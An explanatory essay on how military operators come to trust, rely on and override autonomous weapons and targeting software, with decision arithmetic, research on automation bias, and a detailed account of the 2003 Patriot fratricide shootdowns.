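# How soldiers and commanders trust and override autonomous military systems, and what training and familiarity change

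## What it means to rely on or override a weapon system

Many weapons now carry out some of the steps in finding and attacking a target without human help. Air defence systems classify aircraft and missiles from radar returns, some drones pick out vehicles with onboard cameras, and targeting software ranks places to strike. Someone who operates or supervises such a system, or commands the unit that owns it, eventually has to rely on it or override it. Relying on a system means going along with what it is doing or recommending, and overriding it means stopping, reversing or replacing that action or recommendation.

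Suppose an operator at an air defence battery is watching a radar screen when a new track (the computer's running record of one moving object) appears, and the software labels it a hostile missile. The operator has perhaps twenty seconds to decide whether to fire. The battery has already sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, and has received no reply. An enemy missile would not reply, but neither would a friendly jet with a broken transponder. Holding fire may let a missile kill people on the ground, while firing may kill the crew of a friendly jet.

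### From detection to abort

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) breaks an engagement by the US Army's Patriot air defence system into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which shows where a person can intervene. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot over more than 35 years.

The radar detects an object and the software classifies it. An operator can do little about the radar return but can add information the computer lacks, such as a flight plan or a call from a neighbouring unit. Deciding whether the object is hostile and whether the unit may attack it depends on the rules of engagement, which are the orders that state when a unit may fire, and on the operator's situation awareness, which is their understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The system may then recommend an engagement. Depending on how the unit runs the system, a person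 must either authorise the shot or step in to prevent it. After launch, an operator can still abort a Patriot missile in flight but cannot abort an artillery shell.

Hawley calls the points where operators can influence an engagement "decision leverage points", and designers choose how many to build. Correcting a label early takes a few seconds of attention, whereas aborting a missile in flight requires someone to realise, in the last moments, that it is heading for the wrong object.

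To use a chance to intervene, an operator must also know it exists. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) therefore requires interfaces that make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. It also requires feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The first requirement matters because an operator who is unsure which mode the system is in cannot tell whether doing nothing will stop the system from firing or let it fire.

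### In the loop, on the loop, and neither

A weapon system with a human in the loop cannot fire until a person authorises it, while one with a human on the loop, also called supervisory control, fires unless a person stops it. Patriot's semi-automatic mode is the first kind and its automatic mode is the second. If the operator hesitates, Patriot does not fire in semi-automatic mode but does in automatic mode.

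An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The Pentagon's definition includes on-the-loop systems, in which a supervisor may intervene but the weapon does not need one. Other autonomous weapons have no supervisor once they are under way. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, cites the V2U, a Russian loitering munition, which is a drone that searches an area and then dives on a target. The V2U can reportedly find, choose and attack a target with no radio link to an operator. A commander can override such a weapon only before launch, when deciding where, when and against what to release it.

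The Pentagon's third term, semi-autonomous, covers weapons that engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security roughly equates it with "in the loop", but the terms don't match in every case. A fire-and-forget homing missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person picked the target, even though that person may have no control over it after launch. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of tanks, and it is unclear what the operator has authorised if the formation scatters before the weapons arrive. In 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, and Just Security called for a tighter definition of semi-autonomous.

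Hardware alone does not determine which of these categories a weapon falls into. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final call to engage or abort, which puts the human in the loop. Policy set this control mode, and a new policy could change it without modifying the drone. Autonomy also does not require AI. Israel's Harpy drone was finding and attacking radar emitters in the early 1990s.

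### Weapons and decision-support systems

A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks options, such as targets, for a person to accept or reject, but does not fire weapons itself. Current examples include the Maven Smart System, which US forces reportedly used heavily in the 2026 war against Iran, and Israel's Lavender.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two kinds of system across a targeting cycle of four phases: setting goals, developing target lists and choosing the means of attack, executing the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons are used in the execution phase, while decision-support systems can be used in several phases to flag information, forecast enemy movements or propose actions. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, an attack can follow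 at once, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software leads to harm only if somebody acts on it.

Blanchard and Bruun warn that the person may come to passively approve whatever the software recommends. The indirect route from software to strike is then about as short as the direct one. Overriding the software may mean removing a target from a list, or asking for a second source, hours before a pilot or gun crew hears of the target. The crew that fires may never learn that software proposed the target, in which case it has no machine advice to reject.

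### Trust, reliance and obedience

Trust is a person's expectation that a system will perform as needed, and reliance is the act of following the system or leaving it to operate. The two often occur together, so it is easy to measure one and report it as the other. But an operator who doubts the system's label for a target may still let it fire because there is no time to check, and one who trusts it completely may hold fire because the rules of engagement forbid the shot. A user's beliefs about a system therefore do not show how its advice changed the user's decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, accordingly treats behaviour as something to measure in its own right.

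A third case is obedience, in which a crew follows the machine because it has been ordered or drilled to, whatever its members expect of the machine. Hawley wrote of the crews in two mistaken Patriot shootdowns in 2003 that they "did what they had been trained to do". Obedience and trust lead to the same button press (or, on the loop, the same absence of one), so telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the orders were and what the operator would have done without them. The distinction matters because a lesson on the system's weaknesses will do little for a crew whose standing orders leave it no discretion.

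Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. A classifier may be almost always right about missiles over an empty test range but much less so in crowded airspace, where friendly jets are flying and other radars interfere, so calibrated trust in it would be lower there.

### Four outcomes

A system can be right or wrong, and its operator can rely on it or override it, so there are four possible outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses names for these outcomes in an experiment on pricing used cars, and the same names work well enough for a radar operator's decisions.

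| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator follows it** | Correct adherence: the battery shoots down a real missile, or spares a jet that the system marked as friendly | Detrimental adherence: the battery shoots down a friendly jet marked as hostile, or lets through a missile marked as harmless |
| **The operator rejects it** | Detrimental override: the battery holds fire on a real missile, or shoots at a jet correctly marked as friendly | Corrective override: the battery spares a friendly jet marked as hostile, or stops a missile marked as harmless |

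Each cell of the table includes both a shot and a decision not to shoot, so over-reliance and override can each lead to firing or to holding fire. An operator can kill a friendly crew by overriding a machine that correctly identified their aircraft. Holding fire is not always safe either. The Pentagon's directive makes a similar point in its definition of failure: minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

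Automation bias means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants, and its harm falls in the top right cell. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error it produces. A commission error is acting on the system's wrong advice, for example when a crew fires at a friendly jet because the screen called it a missile. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, for example when a missile gets through because no alarm sounded and nobody was looking. Omission errors belong in the same cell if silence counts as advice that nothing is wrong. The brief traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations, so a crew can show it even if no member is especially credulous.

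Algorithm aversion is rejecting a system's output although the evidence favours following it. The errors it causes fall in the bottom left cell. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that algorithm aversion and automation bias are not two ends of one scale, because a person with well-calibrated trust shows little of either. They also hold that strong automation bias rules out strong aversion. That seems right for one kind of advice at a time but less obviously right for a whole system, since an operator might accept every "hostile" label without checking it and dispute every "friendly" one.

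A single bad outcome does not establish a bias. Suppose a system has been right 99 times in 100 under similar conditions, and an operator who sees no sign of an error follows it in the one case where it is wrong. The result is detrimental adherence, but the decision may still have been sound. Both biases are tendencies, so identifying one requires either a series of decisions or a clear view of the evidence the operator had at the time.

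Overall accuracy also fails to show whether a crew's errors come from following the system or overriding it, as Mishra and colleagues stress. Suppose a system labels 100 tracks as hostile or friendly and gets 80 right. One crew follows every label, so it also gets 80 right. Another follows 64 of the 80 correct labels and overrides 16 of the 20 wrong ones, for a total of 80 right. The first crew made all 20 of its errors by following the system. The second made 4 that way and 16 by overriding correct labels, so the two crews need quite different training.

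It can also be hard to tell whether an operator relied on the machine at all. If the operator would have called a track hostile anyway and the software agrees, firing does not show reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts only cases in which the person's first judgement and the advice differ and one of them is right, then checks whether the person switched. This method requires a record of the first judgement, which usually doesn't exist in combat because the software's label is on the screen from the start.

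### Kinds of evidence

Experiments can provide that record. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a target identification task, then advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, then a chance to change their answer. The researchers knew the truth about each target, so they could sort every response into a cell of the table. But such a study can't reproduce the stakes of a real decision, because no lives depend on the answers. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey and earned a bonus worth 0.1% of their course points for finishing it.

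Shootdown investigations, by contrast, reconstruct real decisions by trained crews, often with logs of what was on the screen and when. But boards of inquiry rarely study cases where a crew was right to trust its system or right not to. Investigations therefore cover mostly the two kinds of error, misplaced trust and misplaced distrust, and cannot give error rates. They also suffer from hindsight. After the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, an Army board found that the officer in charge had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley called this an obvious case of hindsight bias. He was not a neutral reader, since he had warned the Army about automatic firing in 1992, but his objection applies to any inquiry that starts from a known accident.

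Surveys can reach officers, whom few experimenters can get into a laboratory, and can compare them by rank, age and technical knowledge. But surveys measure only what officers say they expect or would do. A major who reports low trust in autonomous weapons may still rely heavily on one when the unit has no other defense against an incoming missile.

In trials and exercises, crews use real equipment, sometimes for long enough to show how their trust changes with use. The Pentagon's directive requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. But an exercise involves few units and no enemy fire, and the organisation running it may want the system to pass. Accounts from recent wars describe actual combat, but much of what happened is secret, and the armies and companies that release the rest have reputations to protect.

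## When overriding a machine improves the result

An override improves the result when the operator knows something the machine doesn't, or weighs the same evidence better. Nobody can be sure beforehand that a particular override will help, but simple arithmetic is enough to work out when firing has the better expected result and how often an operator can reject correct outputs before overriding makes results worse overall.

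### The threshold for firing

Suppose a track has probability p of being hostile. Let C_F be the cost of hitting a friend and C_M the cost of missing an enemy. If the crew fires, it pays C_F whenever the track turns out to be friendly, so the expected cost of firing is (1 − p) × C_F. The expected cost of holding fire is p × C_M. Firing is the better choice when holding fire would cost more, which rearranges to:

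**p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)**

If shooting down a friendly jet and letting a missile through are equally bad, the crew should fire at anything more likely than not to be hostile. If hitting a friendly jet is nine times as bad, perhaps because the missile is heading for an empty field, the crew should fire only when the probability that the target is hostile is above 90%. If the missile is heading for a full barracks and letting it through is four times as bad as hitting a friendly jet, the threshold drops to 20%.

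This calculation ignores the cost of the interceptor, and the law or the rules of engagement may forbid a shot that it supports. An operator with twenty seconds to decide won't estimate the consequences of each choice. In practice, commanders use the rules of engagement to set something like a threshold beforehand, and the operator's job is to judge p.

An override is then worth making only if the operator's information moves p across the threshold. If the threshold is 20% and something odd about the track lowers p from 95% to 60%, the crew should still fire.

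### What a hostile label is worth

In an invented example, an air defence system monitors 1,000 tracks, of which 20 are hostile. It flags 95% of the hostile tracks, which makes 19, and 1% of the 980 friendly ones, which makes about 10. Only 66% of the flagged tracks are hostile, even though the system's error rates are low, because friendly tracks outnumber hostile ones by 49 to 1.

With the same system, 96% of flags would be right if 200 of the 1,000 tracks were hostile, but only 16% would be right if 2 were. So a crew can't judge how much to trust a flag from a test report that gives only the detection and false alarm rates. They also need to know roughly how many enemies are in the air.

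Suppose there is also an IFF query, and that 98% of hostile tracks fail to reply, as do 5% of friendly ones because their transponders are off or faulty.

| | Hostile tracks | Friendly tracks | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Flagged | 19 | 9.8 | 66% |
| Flagged, no reply, IFF working | 18.6 | 0.5 | 97% |
| Flagged, reply received | 0.4 | 9.3 | 4% |
| Flagged, no reply, battery's IFF broken | 19 | 9.8 | 66% |

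With a threshold of 90%, the crew should hold fire on a flag alone and fire if there is also no reply. But if the battery's own IFF equipment is broken, no aircraft can answer it, so the lack of a reply is uninformative and the probability stays near 66%. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will put the probability at 97% and fire. (The US cruiser Gettysburg had an IFF fault when it shot down an American jet in 2024.) An operator who knows about the fault can spare friendly aircraft by overriding the recommendation, even if they are no better than the software at reading radar.

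If the operator thinks there is even a 20% chance that the equipment has failed, the probability that a silent, flagged track is hostile falls to about 89%, just under the threshold. The operator could settle most of the doubt by checking whether known friendly aircraft are still answering.

The calculation treats the flag and the missing reply as separate pieces of evidence. If the software already used the missing reply to flag the track, the operator would be counting it twice. A less obvious form of the same problem arises when one cause produces both signs. For example, damage to a jet may make it fly oddly and also disable its transponder.

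### How selective the operator must be

Over many decisions, the useful figure is the error rate of the operator and the system together. Let e be the system's error rate, h the share of its errors that the operator catches and corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the operator wrongly overrides. The team's error rate is:

**e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f**

The first term counts machine errors the operator doesn't correct, and the second counts errors the operator introduces. Without the operator, the error rate would be e, so the operator helps only if f is below eh / (1 − e), which means that corrective overrides must outnumber detrimental ones.

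Operators have to become more selective about overriding a machine as it improves. If a system is wrong 1% of the time and the operator catches half of its errors, the operator fixes 50 of the 100 errors in 10,000 outputs. The team does worse than the machine alone if the operator also spoils more than 50 of the 9,900 correct outputs, or about 0.5%. Wrongly overriding even 1% of correct outputs raises the error rate from 1% to about 1.5%. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, an operator who catches half of its errors can wrongly override up to 12.5% of correct outputs before doing net harm.

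Counting errors is enough to judge overrides only when all errors are equally bad. Otherwise, overriding hostile labels helps if the number of friends spared times C_F, the harm of hitting a friend, exceeds the number of enemies let through times C_M, the harm of missing an enemy. In the invented example without IFF, suppose an operator spares half of the 9.8 friendly tracks that the system flagged but also blocks a tenth of the 19 correct shots. That spares 4.9 friends and lets 1.9 enemies through, so the overrides do more good than harm unless missing an enemy is more than about 2.6 times as bad as hitting a friend.

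The odds are very different when an operator overrides the system's *friendly* labels. The system leaves 971 tracks unflagged, and only one of them is hostile. An operator who catches that one but also fires at 1% of the friendly tracks will hit nearly ten friends. So h and f need separate values for each kind of label, and an operator who is good at stopping mistaken shots may still do more harm than good by ordering shots that the system didn't recommend.

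### How people come to trust a system

Operators in combat don't know e or h, so they go by how much they trust the system. Much research has examined where that trust comes from. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) sort the information behind it into what the system does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose).

Performance mostly means observed reliability, but trust doesn't simply follow the success rate. It tends to follow a system's worst behaviour, and a poor start does lasting damage even if reliability later improves. A small fault with unpredictable results can reduce trust more than a large, constant one. Trust also takes time to adjust. In experiments with simulated industrial controls, Lee and Moray found that a first-order differential equation could describe its changes. In the simplest form of that equation, trust moves towards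 the level that current performance supports at a rate proportional to the remaining gap. It therefore drops most straight after a fault, then continues to fall more slowly, and it recovers gradually. Their time-series model explained 60% to 86% of the variance in how operators relied on the automation.

Inertia in trust matters for overrides because a system's reliability can change much faster than an operator's trust in it. If jamming begins at noon, a crew may still trust the classifier at 12:05 as much as they did that morning.

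A crew can also trust or distrust a system it has never used, partly because of the system's reputation. People respond more slowly to an alarm after it has sounded falsely, but Lee and See cite an experiment in which gossip understating the false alarm rate offset this effect. A written description of a system's purpose can also produce high trust before the operator has seen it work. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), senior US officers reported more or less trust in hypothetical AI systems based only on descriptions of their features, results and oversight.

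Operators who understand how a system works can adjust their trust to the circumstances. People will keep using automation with a known fault if they can predict when the fault matters and work around it. Lee and See use "specificity" for how closely trust tracks a particular function at a particular time. An operator with the right average trust in an air defence system could still shoot down a friendly jet by extending that trust to a broken IFF (identification friend or foe) set. An operator who knows how the system's label for an aircraft depends on the IFF reply can distrust that label while the set is broken and still trust the rest of the system.

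Distrust can also persist because a crew that never uses a function sees little of how it performs. A crew can still compare target labels with the radar picture without acting on them, but it learns much less about an automatic firing mode that it never switches on.

Operators also compare the machine's ability with their own. Lee and Moray found that people tended to take manual control when they had high confidence in their own ability and low trust in the automation, and to leave the automation running when the reverse was true. That self-confidence can be badly misplaced. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation modelled on their own behaviour that performed exactly as well as they did.

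Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran three experiments, including two in which people had to detect hostile ships. People with more trust in the automated aid and less confidence in themselves used it more. Use of the aid also differed between the easiest and hardest levels of one ship task, and in the next experiment it varied with how heavy people felt their workload was. Patton also reviewed earlier studies and concluded that trust and use are too weakly related for researchers to substitute one for the other.

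*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found a similar result in military pilots. Seventeen active-duty aviators performed four simulated flight tasks at once, with automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. Aviators who were generally inclined to trust technology reported more trust in this system, but neither their general trust nor their trust in the system predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when their workload was high, and more likely to switch it on unprompted for some tasks than others. With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust. Even so, a commander could probably predict whether a crew will override a system better from the crew's workload than from a questionnaire about trust.

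Based on a systematic review of experiments, Hoff and Bashir (2015) proposed a model that covers all of these influences. It divides trust into three layers, which Zhang and colleagues use in a study of automated vehicles. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, and it varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on the task and conditions, such as workload. Learned trust comes from experience with the system and from what the person has heard about it. The model is useful mainly for working out what an intervention could change. For instance, practice with a system alters learned trust but does little about a workload that leaves no time to check.

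### Why reliable systems hide their rare errors

The share of errors the operator catches, h, tends to fall as the machine improves, although the team-error formula treats it as fixed. This is because people have little reason to look for errors in a system that is nearly always right, and they get little practice at finding them. In an invented example, a system is wrong 5% of the time and its operator catches 90% of the errors, so 0.5% of all outputs are uncaught errors. An upgrade cuts the error rate to 1%, but the operator relaxes and catches only 20% of the errors, so uncaught errors rise to 0.8% of outputs. A better machine probably still makes a better team in most cases, but the gain can be much smaller than the machine's test results would lead one to expect.

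In experiments that Lee and See describe, people who monitored highly reliable automation while doing other tasks often missed its failures, whereas people with nothing else to do caught almost all of them. Researchers repeated the work with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults, to check whether inexperience or an unrealistically high failure rate explained the result, and found the same pattern. Giving people ten minutes of manual control during a session made them substantially better at detecting later failures.

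Divided attention only partly explains automation bias. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a literature review, Lyell and Coiera (2017) also found the bias in people doing a single task, usually a diagnosis, where the machine's answer was hard to check. They suggested that cognitive load was the common factor, but the evidence is limited because few of the studies tested the bias statistically against a control condition. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) tested the idea with prescribing software. People missed prescribing errors that the software missed and acted on its wrong alerts, but neither complex tasks nor interruptions made these mistakes more common. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so switching the software off would have been a poor remedy.

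Operators may have good reason not to check a machine's output. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) describes models of monitoring which assume that people decide what to look at by weighing the information's expected value against the effort of getting it. If a system is wrong once in 10,000 outputs and each check takes ten seconds, an operator who checked everything would spend nearly 28 hours for each error found, time taken from other tasks. A sensible checking policy will therefore miss some errors, and it stops being sensible if the error rate rises and nobody tells the operator.

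Commanders who trust a system may also raise its error rate by using it in harder conditions. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, cite evidence that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front. Similarly, a unit whose system has an excellent record in open country might start using it in crowded airspace, where that record is a much weaker guide to its performance.

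Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish between operators who never look at the evidence against the machine and those who see it and follow the machine anyway. The two groups need different remedies. Putting the IFF status next to the hostile label might help an operator who wouldn't otherwise look for it, but it would do little for one who has seen the fault warning and assumes the computer has allowed for it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), even very experienced radiologists deferred to a supposed AI system. After it had given ten correct suggestions, they did much worse on mammograms where its suggestion was wrong.

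### Whether the team beats its better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on human-AI teams. It pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever member was better alone by 0.23. The loss was 0.27 for tasks that involved choosing among set options, as classifying a track does.

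The averages combine two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both, scoring 0.46 standard deviations above the people alone. When the AI was better, the team scored 0.54 below the AI alone. Both results appeared in a single study. On bird photographs, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81% and the team 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone managed only 55% and the team 69%. People's overrides on the bird photographs corrected more AI errors than they introduced, for a net gain of 17 points over the AI. On the hotel reviews, their overrides produced a net loss of 4 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That fits the results, but the pooled experiments didn't test it.

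AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so more tasks probably now resemble the hotel reviews. The experiments make it hard to assume that a human with a veto will improve accuracy, but they don't show that people should stop supervising weapons. They scored average performance on fixed tasks, mostly with ordinary participants, and none of them modelled a broken sensor that only the operator knew about.

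According to *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), when a person works with a detection aid, the team's performance typically falls between the person's and the aid's. With a hard task and a very reliable aid, it approaches the aid's level without reaching it. People don't simply follow a better aid, partly because they expect it to be perfect and overreact when it errs. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites evidence that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is. It also reports that an aid that is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time may be worse than no aid.

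In medicine, most of the 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of work up to October 2025, reported benefits from human-AI teaming. But the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently, and a team can easily do better than a doctor working alone yet worse than the AI alone, which is the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found.

The experiments may have put the humans at a disadvantage. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that a typical one had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. People in those conditions had little chance to learn when the AI tended to fail. In studies that gave feedback along with the AI's explanations, teams outperformed the better of the human or the AI alone by about 0.3 standard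 deviations, while teams given explanations without feedback fell short by about the same amount. The uncertainty range for the feedback estimate includes zero, and no study directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Still, feedback is the most plausible route to better overrides in this literature, because it is hard to judge an explanation without ever learning whether it was right.

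It is hard for air defence crews to learn this way because real engagements are rare, and a crew may wait a long time to find out what it hit, or never learn whether a track it let pass was hostile. Berger and colleagues note that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning. A simulator can give immediate feedback, but only on the failures its designers thought to include.

Another approach is to combine separate judgements instead of letting a person overrule the machine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups of humans and AI systems did better than either doctors or AI alone, because the two made different mistakes that tended to cancel out. An operator who sees only the software's label and the radar return behind it is likely to repeat the software's mistakes.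 A flight plan, a call from a neighbouring unit or a working IFF set makes this much less likely, particularly if the operator forms a view of the track before the label appears.

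## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the limits of human monitoring

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three crew members. Both times the system had labelled a track as an enemy missile, and nobody overrode the label in time. British and American inquiries examined the shootdowns, and Hawley led an Army Research Laboratory team that studied why the crews had relied on the system so heavily.

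### An automatic mode designed for a different war

Hawley considers Patriot's semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorise each shot, only slightly more automated than Hawk, an earlier air defence system. Automatic mode was a much bigger change. An engineer at the main contractor told him that its firing logic came from Safeguard, the first operational US defence against ballistic missiles.

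Safeguard, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s, was meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once people had given it permission to start, the computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable because missing a nuclear warhead would be far worse than a mistaken shot, so the threshold for firing was close to zero, and there would be few friendly aircraft up there to hit. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among many friendly jets, where tracks are more ambiguous and a mistaken shot can easily kill an allied crew. Hawley calls Patriot's logic "brittle", meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably.

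When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to engage Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle each step. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came out of the war very confident in the system. That confidence may have rested on a poor record. According to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reposted news story, the military and the manufacturer claimed success rates of up to 80%, but congressional auditors later found that Patriot had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds.

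Automatic mode also gave crews few "decision leverage points", or chances to influence an engagement. A crew could stop an engagement or abort a missile in flight, but could do little to adjust the logic that led to the shot. It couldn't, for example, set the computer to operate normally but wait for approval on any track that looked odd. A crew that doubted some of the labels could either try to catch the wrong ones at the computer's pace or leave automatic mode and lose the speed it needed against ballistic missiles.

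### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to an air base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March (22 March in Britain). A nearby Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the jet began its descent, its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and the crew's screen showed such a missile heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, so they launched an interceptor. It hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

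The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had passed a check on the ground, but its power supply probably failed later without triggering a cockpit warning. There was a procedure for flying back with a broken IFF, but the crew could follow it only if they knew the IFF was broken.

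The battery could send encrypted IFF queries, but it hadn't loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board of inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes wouldn't have helped if the power failure had disabled the jet's whole transponder. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have recognised the track as a friendly jet whose IFF wasn't working.

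The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's path changed. It put the time available at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put it at less than ten seconds. The British board's figure may run from the jet's first appearance and Hawley's from a later point, but neither source explains the difference. The difference matters because the crew might have had time to call the neighbouring battery in a minute, but not in ten seconds.

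It is also unclear how much of this engagement was automated. Hawley's account implies that the battery was in automatic mode, but the British summary describes the crew deciding to engage and then launching. If the British description is right, requiring a human to authorise every shot wouldn't necessarily have saved the Tornado. The track was labelled hostile, there was no IFF reply, the rules permitted firing, and the crew knew nothing that contradicted the label.

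US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery's misidentification was the immediate cause but that "no single cause was to blame".

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired, so they had batteries leave the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. In automatic mode, a battery fires by itself when the software has labelled a track as a target and a launcher is ready. With its launchers on standby, a battery could still track and classify but couldn't shoot.

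On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from near Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected the track too, and its operators concluded that the missile was aimed at them and the unit they were defending. Each report made the operators more confident that the other reports were correct.

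The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the software had already labelled the track as one, so the battery fired as soon as a launcher became ready. The tactical director either didn't know which mode the battery was in or forgot under pressure. The two interceptors it fired killed the F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

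The Washington Post reported that the command centre had ordered the launch. Central Command's summary, as quoted by NBC News Clone, is closer to Hawley's version. It says that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that two missiles were launched. It also says that this order violated proper procedures, but doesn't explain how.

The accounts also differ on what the operators were looking at. Central Command found that they had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference had created a false track and that nothing was flying where the track appeared. The interceptor, a newer type called PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears the target's predicted position. It found no missile there but detected White's jet.

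If Central Command is right, checking the target's speed might have prevented the shootdown. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, describes a display tab that showed whether a target was moving at the speed of a missile or the slower speed of an aircraft. The interceptors launched before anyone could look at it. If Hawley is right, the track didn't come from the jet, so the tab might have shown a plausible missile speed. It may be impossible to tell who is right, because none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working.

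Either way, agreement between two batteries and a command centre was weaker evidence than it seemed. All three depended on Patriot radars and software, so a shared fault or source of interference could have misled them all.

Riggs also describes two cases in which crews held fire, both based on unnamed Army sources. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen began to show the second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but it was farther back and had more time, so its officers examined the flight data and didn't shoot. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw 15 missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system. The sources believed that the 15 tracks were friendly aircraft, which would make holding fire a corrective override. But if one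 had been a real missile, the officers' distrust could have led to the deaths of the people the battery was there to protect.

### Two errors in 11 engagements

US Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly jets, according to Hawley's 2007 report. The Army described two wrong shots in 11 engagements, or 18%, as an unacceptable rate. Hawley's 2017 account calls all 11 "ballistic missile engagements", which is imprecise even as a description of how the software classified the targets. It labelled one of the jets a ballistic missile, but it labelled the other, a Tornado, an anti-radiation missile.

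The 18% figure is the share of Patriot's shots that were wrong. The chance that Patriot would shoot down a given friendly aircraft was much lower. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties during the 30 days of the war, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights. About 60 batteries were deployed, and the board estimated that they could have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could produce a few mistaken shots. Those few mistakes made up nearly a fifth of all shots because Patriot had so few enemy missiles to shoot at, engaging fewer than one for every 4,000 friendly sorties.

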